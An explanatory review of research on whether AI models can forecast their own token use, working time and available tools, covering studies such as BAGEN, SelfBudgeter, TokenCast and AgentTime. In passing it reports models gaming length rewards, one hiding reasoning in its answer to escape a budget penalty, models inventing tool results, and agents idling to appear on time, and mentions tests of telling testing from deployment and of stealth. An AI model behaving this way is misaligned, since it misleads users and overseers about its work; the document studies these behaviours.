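To test whether models can predict their own token use, Bai and colleagues gave each of the eight models the tools it had used for the repairs and told it to estimate the input and output tokens for each phase of the work instead of fixing the bug. The model could look through the code and run the existing tests before estimating. The prompt included a human-written example that ended with a forecast of 1.25 million input tokens and 18,500 output tokens.

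The researchers compared the forecasts with actual use using Pearson's correlation, which is 0 when two quantities have no linear relation and 1 when one rises exactly in line with the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest correlation for output tokens, 0.39, and Kimi K2 had the highest for input tokens, 0.38. Every model except Kimi K2 predicted its output better than its input, and Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the rest on both. Even the best output forecasts accounted for only about 15 percent of the variation (0.39 squared). They might help a developer identify jobs likely to be expensive, but not set a price.

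All eight models also underestimated their token use. The error was largest for input tokens, where forecasts stayed within a narrow range while actual use reached the millions. This would happen if models counted each file once and did not count the times it was read again in later rounds, although the study did not test this. In context anxiety, by contrast, models overestimate length. A developer can correct the underestimates using past records, as with overconfidence about success, but the correlation stays as weak as before.

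Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4 used more than twice as many tokens on the estimate as on the repair, so letting them attempt the repair and counting the tokens would have used fewer. Sonnet 4.5 used about a third as many tokens on the estimate as on the repair, and GPT-5.2 used less than 6 percent as many.

Without the example in the prompt, most models did not reliably stick to estimating, so the researchers could test only Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. These two models' correlations fell to between 0.12 and 0.21, and they underestimated by more. Some of the modest accuracy in the main results therefore seems to have come from a person's demonstration of how to estimate, rather than from the models' knowledge of themselves.

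### Forecasts made during the work

An agent's forecasts of its token use should improve by halfway through a repair, because it has seen the code, the first test results and how fast it is using tokens. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined this in *BAGEN* with GPT-5.2 Instant, Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3-235B.

The researchers first let an agent carry out a task and recorded each turn, the tokens it used and the final outcome. For every turn except the last, they then showed the same model the recording up to that turn, added a summary of the tokens used so far, and asked how many more the run would need. The model could answer with a lower and an upper bound, or with "impossible" if it thought the task could no longer succeed within the budget. The researchers compared each answer with what had happened in the run. Because they asked after the run had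 ended, the estimates did not add to its token count.

The researchers used four environments. Three had budgets in tokens: software repairs from SWE-bench, questions that take several searches to answer (Search-R1), and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In the fourth, the agent ran a simulated electronics distributor and had to reach a certain amount of cash within limits on spending, time and warehouse space. For the software repairs, the researchers counted only the new tokens in each turn and left out the reread history, so the models had an easier quantity to predict than in the study by Bai and colleagues.

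Lin and colleagues scored the intervals on runs that succeeded. An interval that contains the true remaining amount *R* gets

score = 1 − (upper bound − lower bound)/*R*,

with a minimum of 0, and an interval that misses *R* gets 0. Suppose that 1,000 tokens remain.

| Estimate | Contains 1,000? | Width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1,000 | yes | 0 | 1 |
| 800 to 1,100 | yes | 300 | 0.7 |
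| 400 to 1,500 | yes | 1,100 | 0 |
| 400 to 900 | no | 500 | 0 |
| "impossible" | no | none | 0 |

This rule favours confident guesses over intervals that reflect an agent's uncertainty. If an agent thinks 500 and 2,000 remaining tokens are equally likely, an interval covering both is 1,500 tokens wide and scores 0 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, for an average of 0.125. Guessing exactly 2,000 scores 0.5 on average. The models were also asked for the tightest interval that still contained the true figure, with no target such as being right 90 percent of the time. Frequent misses therefore don't necessarily show that a model is overconfident, and the direction of the misses is better evidence.

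### Optimism and late alarms

The table gives the percentage of intervals that contained the true figure, with the model's success rate on the tasks in brackets. It gives no success rate for the warehouse, because Lin and colleagues set the targets there so that half the runs would fail.

| Model | SWE-bench | Search-R1 | Sokoban | Warehouse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 30 (72) | 23 (76) | 46 (56) | 36 |
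| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 22 (69) | 37 (71) | 45 (52) | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 (69) | 21 (54) | 9 (39) | 50 |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 44 (58) | 21 (68) | 36 (35) | 25 |
| Qwen3-235B | 7 (33) | 0 (35) | 11 (7) | 17 |

In all 20 combinations of model and environment, when models mispredicted the tokens a task would take, their predictions were more often too low than too high, and this held at every stage of a run. Gemini and Qwen were the most optimistic, while Sonnet and Opus came closest to erring equally in both directions. Within an environment, weaker models tended to be more optimistic. The difficulty of foreseeing tool results can't explain the tendency to underestimate, because that alone would produce errors in both directions.

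Models were also slow to predict failure in runs that went on to fail. After such a run had used 60 percent of its budget, they still called the task feasible more than 70 percent of the time, and the rate fell sharply only in the last fifth of the run. Part of this delay may come from the wording. The question was whether the agent *can* still finish, and a model that estimates a one-in-five chance of success has no reason to answer "impossible". Asking for a probability would have shown whether the models' confidence was falling before they called the task impossible.

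Extra information did not reliably improve the models' feasibility judgements. Lin and colleagues scored these judgements with macro-F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and averages the results for "feasible" and "impossible". Gemini's score on Sokoban was 21.9 points higher across all turns than on the first turn alone, but Qwen's score on SWE-bench was 12.5 points lower. For the warehouse, the researchers also compared the models with a simple projection that multiplies average use per turn by the number of turns left. The models predicted storage space better than this projection, especially early on, but the projection was often just as good for spending.

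Lin and colleagues' main claim is that good agents aren't necessarily good forecasters, and they support it with a correlation of about 0.35. But they report that number for three different pairs of measures: task success and interval hits, task success and feasibility judgements, and interval hits and feasibility judgements. They say the correlation between success and feasibility covers all 20 combinations, but only 15 have a success rate. When calculated from their published results, the correlation of task success is about 0.44 with interval hits and 0.45 with feasibility judgements. Interval hits and feasibility judgements correlate at about 0.33 across all 20 combinations, so the reported 0.35 is most likely the correlation between those two.

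With 15 data points, a correlation of 0.44 is compatible with anything from no relation to a strong one. The individual results are more convincing. Opus 4.7 answered the most Search-R1 questions correctly, but Sonnet 4.6 gave better intervals. Gemini was best at judging whether a Sokoban run would succeed but worst at estimating how many tokens it would use.

### Training a model to forecast

A model may forecast poorly because it lacks the ability or because it was never trained to use the ability it has. Lin and colleagues tried to separate these explanations by fine-tuning a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 794 examples from Sokoban runs, each paired with the correct answer. Its accuracy at judging feasibility rose from 25.5 percent to about 90 percent. They conclude that the model already had the ability and needed only the right format.

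The results don't fully support that conclusion. Half of the test cases were feasible, so random guessing would score 50 percent, and the untrained model's 25.5 percent probably reflects many unusable answers. The training may also have taught the model something new, such as how many tokens a puzzle of this size normally takes. Tests on unfamiliar tasks fit this second explanation. Models trained on Sokoban or Search-R1 and then tested on the other task earned only 17 to 36 percent of the reward they had earned on their training task. In two of these three tests, none of the models' intervals contained the true figure.

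Intervals were harder to learn. The untrained model's intervals contained the true figure in 10.5 percent of cases. Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning that rewarded narrow, correct intervals raised this to 47 percent. The midpoints of the trained model's intervals were typically off by 28 percent. Reinforcement learning alone failed. In some runs the model answered "impossible" every time, and in another it gave single numbers instead of intervals.

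Training can bring the figure above 47 percent. A model trained to give bounds 1,000 tokens either side of the true figure was right about 90 percent of the time, but an interval that wide is of little use for a puzzle with a budget of 2,500 tokens. In the warehouse task, intervals for spending were right 78.5 percent of the time after training, with a typical midpoint error of 16 percent. How well a model can learn to forecast seems to depend heavily on the task.

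### Stopping runs that look hopeless

Even a weak forecast can save tokens if someone acts on it. Lin and colleagues calculated that ending each run the first time the model answered "impossible" would have saved between 28 percent (Opus 4.7) and 64 percent (GPT-5.2) of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. These figures are averages, and the ranges across the five models show large differences between environments.

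| Environment | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms per estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 0–19% | 0–1.2% |
| Sokoban | 11–48% | 0–1.5% |
| SWE-bench | 7–51% | 0% |
| Warehouse | 42–91% | 3.9–14.8% |

The warehouse accounts for much of the saving and nearly all of the false alarms. The researchers created its failures by taking finished runs and drawing targets and limits at random until a run no longer met them, so some goals may have been obviously out of reach. The warehouse's false-alarm rates also look too low. They appear to be calculated from all 128 runs (about 1,280 estimates), but a false alarm can occur only in the 64 runs that could succeed. Counting only those runs would roughly double the rates. Because one "impossible" is enough to end a run, the risk of a false alarm is also higher over a whole run than at any single turn.

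The results on software repairs are more encouraging. No model raised a false alarm, and across the five models the rule would have stopped 44 of the 125 failed runs early. But the reported savings don't include the tokens spent on asking. If a harness asks at every turn, the model has to reread the whole history each time, which could use up a good part of the savings on a long repair. Asking every ten turns would use fewer tokens but catch failures later.

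### Reasoning budgets that a model sets for itself

When a model answers a question in one response, it can decide how long to write, and no tool results can disrupt its plan. But asking it to keep to a given length doesn't ensure that it will. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-8B used 433 tokens of reasoning when the prompt asked for 256, and 735 when it asked for 1,024. Its reasoning moved towards the length the problem seemed to need, and its accuracy was the same at every budget.

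*SelfBudgeter* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trained models to predict their token use better. The model writes a token budget, then a solution of about that length. A user can also set the budget. The researchers first ran an existing open model on mathematics problems and recorded each answer's length and whether it was right. They then fine-tuned the model on 3,630 correct solutions, with the true length filled in as the budget, so that it learned the format.

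In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model earned between 0.5 and 1 for a correct answer and between −0.5 and 0 for a wrong one, depending on how well the length matched the budget. With a budget of 1,000 tokens and a tolerance of 20 percent, any length outside 800 to 1,200 earned the minimum for a correct or wrong answer. Within that range, a correct answer earned most at 800 tokens, which discouraged padding, and a wrong one earned most at 1,200, which encouraged more reasoning where the model was failing. The model also lost 0.4 if it set a budget longer than the original model's correct answer.

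The answers became 61 percent shorter on average for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, with little loss of accuracy.

| Test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73% | 84% | 2,865 | 1,232 |
| MATH500 (harder problems) | 75% | 78% | 5,327 | 2,327 |
| AIME 2025 (competition problems) | 22% | 21% | 14,444 | 4,288 |

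Li and colleagues compared shortened GSM8K answers with the originals in cases where both were right, and attributed 96 percent of the reductions to dropping conversational filler.

In the version that kept to its budgets best, 96 percent of answers were within 50 percent of the stated budget and 65 percent were within 20 percent. This version solved only 63 percent of the problems in the MATH benchmark. Another version, which started from harder examples with longer solutions, solved 74 percent, but only 78 percent of its answers were within 50 percent of the budget.

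These figures look far better than those for agents, but they measure how well the model keeps to a length it has set rather than how well it foresees the length it will need. The stated budgets do carry some information, because they rose steadily with the difficulty of the problems. But the reward can also distort them. When the researchers kept the tolerance fixed and loose, the model learned to set inflated budgets and then finish near the lower limit, where correct answers earned the most reward. They countered this by tightening the tolerance as training went on.

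*Efficient Reasoning on the Edge* (2026) reports another way a model got around such a reward. The model was being trained to keep its reasoning within a budget given in the prompt. Early in training, it learned to close its reasoning section quickly and continue reasoning in the answer, where the penalty did not apply. Developers who rely on such a budget therefore need to check that it covers every token the model writes.

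Other work extends the idea to longer jobs. *ROI-Reasoning* (2026) gives a model several problems in a row and one budget for all of them, so it has to decide which to attempt and how much to save for later. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) applies budgets to agents. Before each step, the agent declares how many tokens the step will use and must keep to that number. Afterwards, the harness reports how many it used and how many remain. Only the tokens the agent writes count against the budget, not the task description or the results from its environment. The agent can therefore control how much of the budget it uses, but the budget leaves out input tokens, which make up most of the use in software repairs.

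### Forecasts from outside the model

A developer who has records of past runs can forecast token use without asking the model. *TokenCast* (Ouyang, Yue and colleagues, 2026) does this with decision trees, a simple kind of statistical model, using features such as the length of the current request, the number of steps left in the agent's plan and the number of recent calls without progress. The predictor makes no further calls to a language model, and its forecasts for an entire software repair take a total of about 33 milliseconds of computing time.

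The predictor treats rereading explicitly. It divides a run into segments and predicts three numbers for each: the number of model calls, the growth of the context, and the remaining cost. If segment B follows segment A, and the context had *L* tokens when A began, then

cost of B = calls in B × (*L* + growth during A) + remaining cost of B.

Suppose an agent opens a log file that adds 5,000 tokens to its context and then makes 30 more calls. The file adds 150,000 input tokens to the rest of the run, and the formula assigns them to the decision to open it. In the study by Bai and colleagues, the models' forecasts were weakest for this kind of token use.

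Ouyang and colleagues collected 11,712 runs by six models on 240 tasks. They compared the predictor's forecasts with the models' own and with those of three existing methods for predicting response length. Some of those methods use a model's internal signals of how much output remains. The table gives the average error in tokens on software repairs for two of the models.

| Model and time of forecast | TokenCast | Model's own forecast |
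|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, before the task | 144,000 | 152,000 |
| GPT-5.4, during the task | 80,000 | 126,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, before the task | 192,000 | 221,000 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, during the task | 124,000 | 173,000 |

Before the task, the outside predictor's error was 2.2 percent higher than that of the best alternative in each case, averaged over all models and benchmarks. Once calls had been completed, its error was 27.8 percent lower. So information that can improve a forecast becomes available during a run, and the models made less use of it in their own forecasts.

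Ouyang and colleagues also compared the models' forecasting error with that of always predicting the median of past runs by the same model on the same benchmark. For software repairs, averaged over the points in a run at which they tested, GPT-5.4's forecasts had 94 percent of the median's error and Qwen3.8-27B's had 82 percent. Even after inspecting the task, GPT-5.4 was only slightly more accurate than a prediction based on past token counts alone.

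The study also asked for intervals that should contain the true figure 90 percent of the time, the kind of target that was missing from BAGEN. At the start of a task, the models' intervals contained it 53 percent of the time and TokenCast's 82 percent. TokenCast's intervals were about twice as wide, at 752,000 tokens on average. To weigh width against misses, the researchers used a standard interval score in which lower is better. For a 90 percent interval,

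score = width + 20 × distance by which the interval misses.

If 1,000 tokens remain, an interval from 800 to 1,100 scores 300, which is its width. An interval from 400 to 900 scores 2,500, which is its width of 500 plus 20 times the 100 tokens by which it misses. Lower scores are better, and under this rule a forecaster does best by reporting its real uncertainty. At the start of a task, TokenCast's average score was 1.5 million and the models' was 3.3 million. The models gave narrower intervals, but the penalties for misses outweighed the benefit of the narrower width, which is direct evidence that the models were overconfident about token use.

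Ouyang and colleagues replayed 288 GPT-5.4 repairs under a range of budgets. With stopping rules based on TokenCast's forecasts, the runs used 21 percent fewer tokens than with a fixed limit, and the same share reached their recorded end. The replay did not measure whether those runs had solved the task.

TokenCast needs records of similar tasks. On a type of task absent from its training data, its errors were 31 percent higher than those of the models' own forecasts at the start of a call and 47 percent higher when predicting the rest of a task. With examples from 20 tasks of the new type, its errors were 18 and 15 percent lower than the models' own, respectively. Until a developer has collected those examples, asking the model is the better option.

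## How well models predict how long they will take

A model without a clock can't convert even a correct forecast of its token count into a time, because it can't measure how fast it generates tokens or how long its tools take. The harness also affects how long a task takes, because it changes the number of turns an agent takes. According to *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, a forum report from the AI safety research programme MATS, GPT models took about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex, OpenAI's programming harness.

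### Forecasts for tasks that take seconds

*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* (Garikaparthi, 2026) asked four models to forecast how many seconds they would need for each of 68 tasks, such as writing a function or summarising a text, and then timed them. The tasks took between 1 and 90 seconds. GPT-5's forecasts were typically 6.1 times too long and GPT-4o's 3.6 times. Two small open models, OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-8B, typically underestimated the time they needed, and their forecasts did not correlate significantly with the real durations.

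Garikaparthi tested whether models could tell which of two tasks would take longer. When the tasks were paired at random, the models were right almost every time, because many pairs differed by a factor of two to four. On 26 pairs chosen to be difficult, they scored between 46 and 58 percent, where guessing would give 50. GPT-5 got only 2 of 11 right when the task labelled as harder was actually quicker, which Garikaparthi takes as a sign that it judges time by apparent difficulty.

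That evidence is weak. The tasks in one of those pairs took 9.4 and 10.1 seconds, and the other three models got about half of the same 11 pairs right. If all four models were guessing, at least one would do as badly as GPT-5 about one time in eight. The results fit a simpler description, in which models can tell a short task from a much longer one but can't tell which of two similar-length tasks will take longer.

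### A flat guess on ProgramBench

The MATS project studied longer tasks. Its full paper, *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), came out in October 2026 and includes the forum report's early experiments on ProgramBench, where an agent must rebuild a program from scratch, given the compiled version and its documentation. Claude Opus 4.8 worked in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex. Each had to state a forecast in the first line of its output before doing the task.

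| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 99 minutes | 72 minutes |
| Average duration | 85 minutes | 17.5 minutes |
| Range of durations | 10–177 minutes | 5–38 minutes |
| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Compression exponent | 0.24 | 0.19 |

Opus 4.8 looks well informed until one checks whether its forecasts changed with the task. The compression exponent measures this. It is the slope *β* in

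log(forecast) = *α* + *β* × log(duration).

An exponent of 1 means forecasts grow in proportion to the real duration, and 0 means the model gives the same forecast for every task. With an exponent of 0.24, a task that takes ten times as long gets a forecast only 1.7 times as long. Opus's longest run took almost 18 times as long as its shortest, but the fitted forecast only doubles over that range.

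Both models forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks, and Opus's runs happened to average 85 minutes. On its runs of under 25 minutes, Opus's forecasts were as far off as GPT-5.5's for the same tasks. The exponent slightly understates forecasting skill, because a run's length depends partly on luck that no forecast could anticipate, so even an ideal forecaster would score below 1. But luck alone is unlikely to bring the exponent down to 0.2.

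Giving the models more information did not consistently make their forecasts more accurate. In a follow-up with Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers collected forecasts in separate sessions: from the task description alone, with documentation added, and with tools to try out the program as well. Sol's predicted times grew longer with each addition. Sol tended to stop after about half an hour regardless of the program, and knowing this would have made it easy to forecast how long it would take.

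### Forecasts across many kinds of task

The project's own test suite, also called AgentTime, draws tasks from 18 existing benchmarks. In the forum report's version, Fable 5 predicted runs would take 3.1 times as long as they did, based on 124 successful runs (those scoring at least 95 percent). GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 9.9 times the actual duration on 136 successful runs. Over all runs, the ratios were about 3 for Fable 5 and 7 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

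The paper tested three models on a revised suite of 222 tasks and found much smaller overestimates. In the table, "typical miss" is the average factor by which a forecast was wrong in either direction. A model that forecasts twice the actual duration on one task and half on another has no overall bias but a typical miss of 2.

| Model | Median forecast | Median duration | Forecast ÷ duration | Typical miss | Compression exponent |
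|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 15 min | 13 min | 1.3 | 2.6 | 0.89 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 15 min | 10 min | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 15 min | 6 min | about 3 | 3.8 | 0.89 |

Some of Sol's improvement from 7 to 3 may come from the choice of tasks. The forum report found the worst overestimates on short tasks. Exam questions made up 78 of its 235 tasks, compared with 52 of 222 in the paper.

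The exponents near 1 on AgentTime may partly reflect newer models than those that gave flat guesses on ProgramBench, but the suites also cover different ranges of work. AgentTime runs from exam questions to research projects that last for hours, so a model can get a high exponent just by telling these kinds of work apart. ProgramBench contains one kind of work, and the forecasts there barely changed from task to task. A user can therefore learn from a forecast whether an agent needs seconds or hours, but probably not whether it will finish before a meeting.

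It is also surprising that models tend to overestimate how long they will take, since they mostly underestimate how many tokens they will use. Together, these errors imply a generation speed much lower than the real one. According to the forum report, agents do tend to underestimate their generation speed, but no study has compared time and token forecasts on the same runs.

### Whose time the models forecast

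Most writing about how long work takes is about human work. To test whether the models' forecasts come from this writing, the researchers ran 4,100 fresh sessions in which they asked Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long a task would take "you", "a frontier AI agent" or "a skilled human professional". Fable's forecasts for a person were about four times as long as those for itself, and Sol's were about three times as long. Replacing "complete" with "finish" changed the forecasts by only about 10 percent, so phrasing does not explain the gap.

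How far the models' forecasts for themselves differ from human durations therefore depends on the task. The models forecast about the same time as a person would need on short tasks, and about a tenth of that time on long ones. For rebuilding LuaJIT, a compiler for the programming language Lua, Fable forecast 8 hours for itself and 4,000 hours for a person. On tasks that involve operating a desktop computer, both models forecast that a person would be faster.

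Models overestimate their time most on short tasks, where they also predict they will be no faster than people. This would fit if they start from the time a person would take and shorten it too little. The test can't confirm this explanation because nobody timed people on the same tasks.

There is little sign that the forecasts are specific to the agent doing the task. Both models forecast only slightly less time for themselves than for "a frontier AI agent". The forum report also found that the models gave about the same forecasts in Claude Code and Codex, even though the harness changes how many turns they take.

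### Recalling how long a finished task took

A finished run should be easier to judge than a future one. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked Fable 5.1, Sol and Astra how long each of 23 completed tasks had taken, and removed information in stages. With a tool that reported the elapsed time, the answers were almost exact. Without it, the models did about equally well whether they kept their other tools, lost all tools or received only a replayed transcript. (The forum report had found that replaying the transcript already made the estimates worse.)

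Accuracy fell sharply once the researchers removed timestamps and other time cues from the transcript. Sol's typical miss rose from 1.07 to 5.4, and Fable's and Astra's rose to about 2.6. Ordinary transcripts are full of such cues. Test programs print lines like "Finished in 2.34s", and file listings show when each file last changed. Many agents searched their own transcripts for these cues, so much of their accurate recall came from reading recorded times.

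Removing the cues also removed the models' encrypted reasoning, which may exaggerate the effect. Reasoning probably takes up most of the time on an exam question, so a transcript without it gives the model very little to judge by. Without the exam questions, the typical misses were 2.0 for Fable, 1.7 for Sol and 1.4 for Astra.

A model without a clock can still estimate elapsed time from the length of the transcript. In an earlier set of 200 runs per harness, the number of visible events in the transcript correlated with the true duration slightly better than the models' own reports did. The correlations were 0.91 for event counts and 0.86 for reports in Claude Code, and 0.52 and 0.48 in Codex.

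The forum report added that the durations the models reported still had a correlation of 0.4 with the true durations after controlling for transcript length, and concluded that agents track more than the number of tokens. They may, but timestamps in the transcript could produce the same correlation without any internal sense of time. The paper omits the 0.4 figure and says its correlations do not show that the models' answers contain any information beyond transcript length.

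A short response can also take longer to generate than a long one, for instance when the server is busy. Wang and colleagues gave models the timestamps and token counts for two responses, the shorter of which had taken longer. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models identified the slower response in only 13 and 16 percent of cases, because they mostly judged by length. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, was right in 99 percent.

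While an agent waits, it has no text from which to judge how much time has passed. The forum report examined 6,070 pauses in AI Village, a project in which agents from several developers work together, and found that errors in judging time more than doubled when the agents had been idle. Agents also copied each other, typically giving an estimate within 2 minutes of one they had seen, compared with 19 minutes in matched cases. Agreement between agents is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is right. *Learning to Wait* (2025) addresses a practical version of this problem, in which an agent must decide how long to sleep while a download or other outside process finishes.

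### Working for a set length of time

In its main experiment, AgentTime told agents to work on a task for the whole of a specified period, from about a minute to 60 hours. Each agent did every task three times with a different period each time, the longest typically 16 times the shortest. Agents could check a clock throughout.

| | Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended within 5% of the requested time | 4% | 39% | 63% |
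| Typical miss | 2.9 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Increase in duration when asked for 16 times as long | 1.9× | 5.0× | 12.1× |

Astra kept time well although its forecasts were typically off by a factor of 2.9, so a model can evidently follow a clock without knowing how long a task will take. The gap between Fable and Astra persisted when each model ran in the other's harness, so it comes mainly from the models.

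Fable missed the requested working times for at least two reasons. On the longest requests, it stopped early in 89 percent of cases, usually because it treated the task as done, so those misses reveal little about its sense of time. It exceeded the shortest requested times in 79 percent of cases, sometimes because it lost track of time. When asked to spend 75 seconds on a chemistry question, for example, it reasoned for ten minutes before first checking the clock, counted the 75 seconds from that point, and answered after 15 minutes.

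An agent can finish on time without working the whole time. Of 49 on-time Astra runs on agent tasks that the researchers read, 14 ended with the agent sleeping after it appeared to have finished. Extra time often brought little benefit anyway, since scores were the same at the longest and shortest requested times for nearly two thirds of tasks.

Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Timely Machine*, instead gave models a timer and a hard limit of three quarters of the time they normally needed for a problem. On the MATH benchmark, GPT-5.1 met the limit in 34 percent of cases and used the timer in only 8 percent. Training raised the on-time rate of Qwen3-8B from 48 to 56 percent on MATH, and from 30 to 53 percent on harder competition problems. During reinforcement learning, the researchers scaled the reported generation time up or down to imitate slower or faster hardware, so the model could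 not rely on one fixed speed.

### Acting on a deadline

A model that knows its time limit may still fail to act on it. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues*, Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate a job offer within four to six minutes. GPT-5.1 agents reached a deal in 4 percent of negotiations when they were told the limit only at the start, and in 32 percent when every message included the time left. Nearly all succeeded when the limit was on the number of turns instead, so the agents were able to negotiate.

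The agents could have estimated the time themselves, because the prompt said that messages used up time at 150 words per minute. An average message of 93 words took 37 seconds, so about six fit in four minutes. In a later round, the researchers told some agents to keep track of the time before each move.

| Deals reached | Told the limit once | Told to track the time | Shown the time left |
|---|---|---|---|
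| GPT-5.1 | 2% | 36% | 24% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43% | 56% | 70% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16% | 14% | 35% |

GPT-5.1 did better with its own time estimates, or with repeated reminders to hurry that gave no figure, than with an exact countdown. Its main difficulty seems to have been acting on the deadline rather than working out how much time was left. The countdown helped GPT-5-mini, but tracking time itself did not.

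*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026) examines whether agents call a tool again when enough time has passed for their information to be out of date. Even with timestamps, no model scored above 65 percent on the paper's normalised measure of agreement with human judgement. Prompting helped most models little, but training them for this decision showed more promise.

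## How well models know which tools and access they have

The harness usually puts a list of the model's tools in its context, with each tool's name, what it does and the arguments it takes. To use a tool, the model writes a call, and the harness runs it and returns the result. In the login repair, the list might contain a tool for reading files, one for editing them and one for running tests.

Training leads a model to expect tools it may not have, because it has learned from many transcripts in which agents had other tools. *Closed-World Resolution Against Tool Hallucination in LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a model that has often seen a tool called "delete_file" and calls "wipe_disk", a tool it wasn't given. A model can also add an argument that a real tool doesn't accept. *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) counts both as "tool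 hallucination", along with calls to a real tool that is irrelevant to the task.

Even a correct list of tools usually omits whether each tool is currently working and whether its effects reach the real world. A model given such a list can therefore still be wrong about its affordances.

| Error | Example in the login repair |
|---|---|
| Inventing a tool | The agent calls a tool for restarting the server, which isn't on its list. |
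| Offering an action no tool supports | It promises to email the team, but it can't send email. |
| Denying a tool it has | It tells the engineer that it can't run tests, although it can. |
| Trusting a broken tool | The test tool returns nothing, and the agent reports that all tests passed. |
| Misjudging what its actions reach | It deletes accounts from what it takes for a test database, but the database is live. |

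### The Situational Awareness Dataset

In 2024, Laine and colleagues released the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), an early attempt to measure this kind of knowledge. It has over 12,000 questions in 16 tasks, according to *SAD*, Inspect Evals' documentation for an open version of the test. Some tasks test whether a model recognises its own writing or can tell testing from deployment. The task closest to tools, "influence", tests whether a model knows what it can affect in the world.

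When Inspect Evals reran the influence questions in December 2025, Claude 3 Haiku got 58 percent right and Claude 3 Opus got 83.5 percent. Only the prompt for Opus included a reminder that it was a language model, which may explain part of the gap.

For newer models, the available scores combine the influence task with four other multiple-choice tasks. TakeOverBench's *Situational Awareness* lists combined scores of 59 percent for GPT-4o, 67 for Claude 3 Opus, 79 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 85 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. It lists no models from 2026.

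*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) questions what SAD measures, because SAD scores correlate moderately with scores on a test of general knowledge. A more important limitation for tools is that SAD's answers are fixed, while a model's affordances depend on the harness it runs in. A model may know that a language model can't send email by itself and still fail to notice that it has an email tool in the current session.

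Later tests put models in a particular environment. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) used eleven tasks in which a model had to reason about itself and its surroundings to reach a goal. None of the models showed situational awareness that the researchers considered concerning, but the work first circulated in 2025, so it doesn't cover current models.

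### Noticing that a tool is missing

Treviño, Contant and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Failures in Tool-Augmented Language Models*, tested whether models notice when a tool they need is missing. They collected 906 working web tools and created 575 tasks that required them. For each task, they then removed a necessary tool from the model's list and left the others in place. The benchmark is meant to represent both broken and missing tools, but it represents both by removing the tool from the list, so it doesn't show whether a model can recognise a broken tool that is still listed.

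The researchers asked each model whether it had the right tools for the task, and it could answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They scored the answers as

tool awareness = ("no" answers + "I don't know" answers) / all answers.

A model that always answers "no" would get a perfect score on this measure. The last column of the table therefore averages this score with the score on the original tasks, where every tool was present and the right answer was "yes". A model that gives the same answer every time gets 50.

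| Model | Correct with a tool missing | Correct with all tools present | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70% | 94% | 82 |
| Llama 70B | 36% | 99% | 67.5 |
| GPT-4o | 6% | 100% | 53 |
| Llama 8B | 2% | 100% | 51 |
| Llama 405B | 2% | 100% | 51 |
| Qwen-72B | 3% | 94% | 48.5 |

Four of these six models, all now old, did about as well as they would have by always answering "yes". Models that completed more tasks also weren't consistently better at noticing missing tools. With all tools present, Llama 405B completed 53 percent of the tasks and Llama 70B completed 31 percent, but Llama 405B almost never noticed when a tool was missing.

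Some of the missing tools were easy to do without, such as one that tells a random joke. Claude completed 41 percent of these tasks anyway, so "yes" was sometimes a reasonable answer. On the 314 tasks where the missing tool had no easy substitute, Claude's awareness was 85 percent and GPT-4o's was 9 percent.

Most of that gap comes from "I don't know" answers. The two models answered "no" at similar rates, 9 percent for Claude and 6 percent for GPT-4o on these 314 tasks. They had been told that answering "no" would skip the task, which may have discouraged that answer. Claude's doubts had little effect on what it did next. When it could ask a person for help, it did so in only 27 percent of these tasks.

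### Reasoning and invented tools

A model that overlooks a missing tool may make one up. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens, using requests that called for 296 different tools. In the no-tool test, the model has no tools and the user asks it to use one by name. In the distractor test, it has one irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The questions can't be answered without the missing tool, so the model should say that the tool isn't available. When a user asked Qwen2.5-7B to look up a restaurant with a tool that didn't exist, it replied that it had used the tool and found the address "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

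Another model, DeepSeek-R1, judged the responses by strict rules, counting it as hallucination if a model invented a tool, used the irrelevant tool, or answered without any tool. In the no-tool test, the user's request implies that the tool exists, and the prompt never says that the model has none. The rates therefore include some ordinary guessing and some cases where the model went along with the user's mistake.

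The researchers mainly wanted to know whether training a model to reason makes hallucination more common. They used reinforcement learning to train one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on tasks that required tools, and had it write out its reasoning before each call. They trained a second copy the same way but without the reasoning. They also tried two remedies for hallucination on the reasoning copy.

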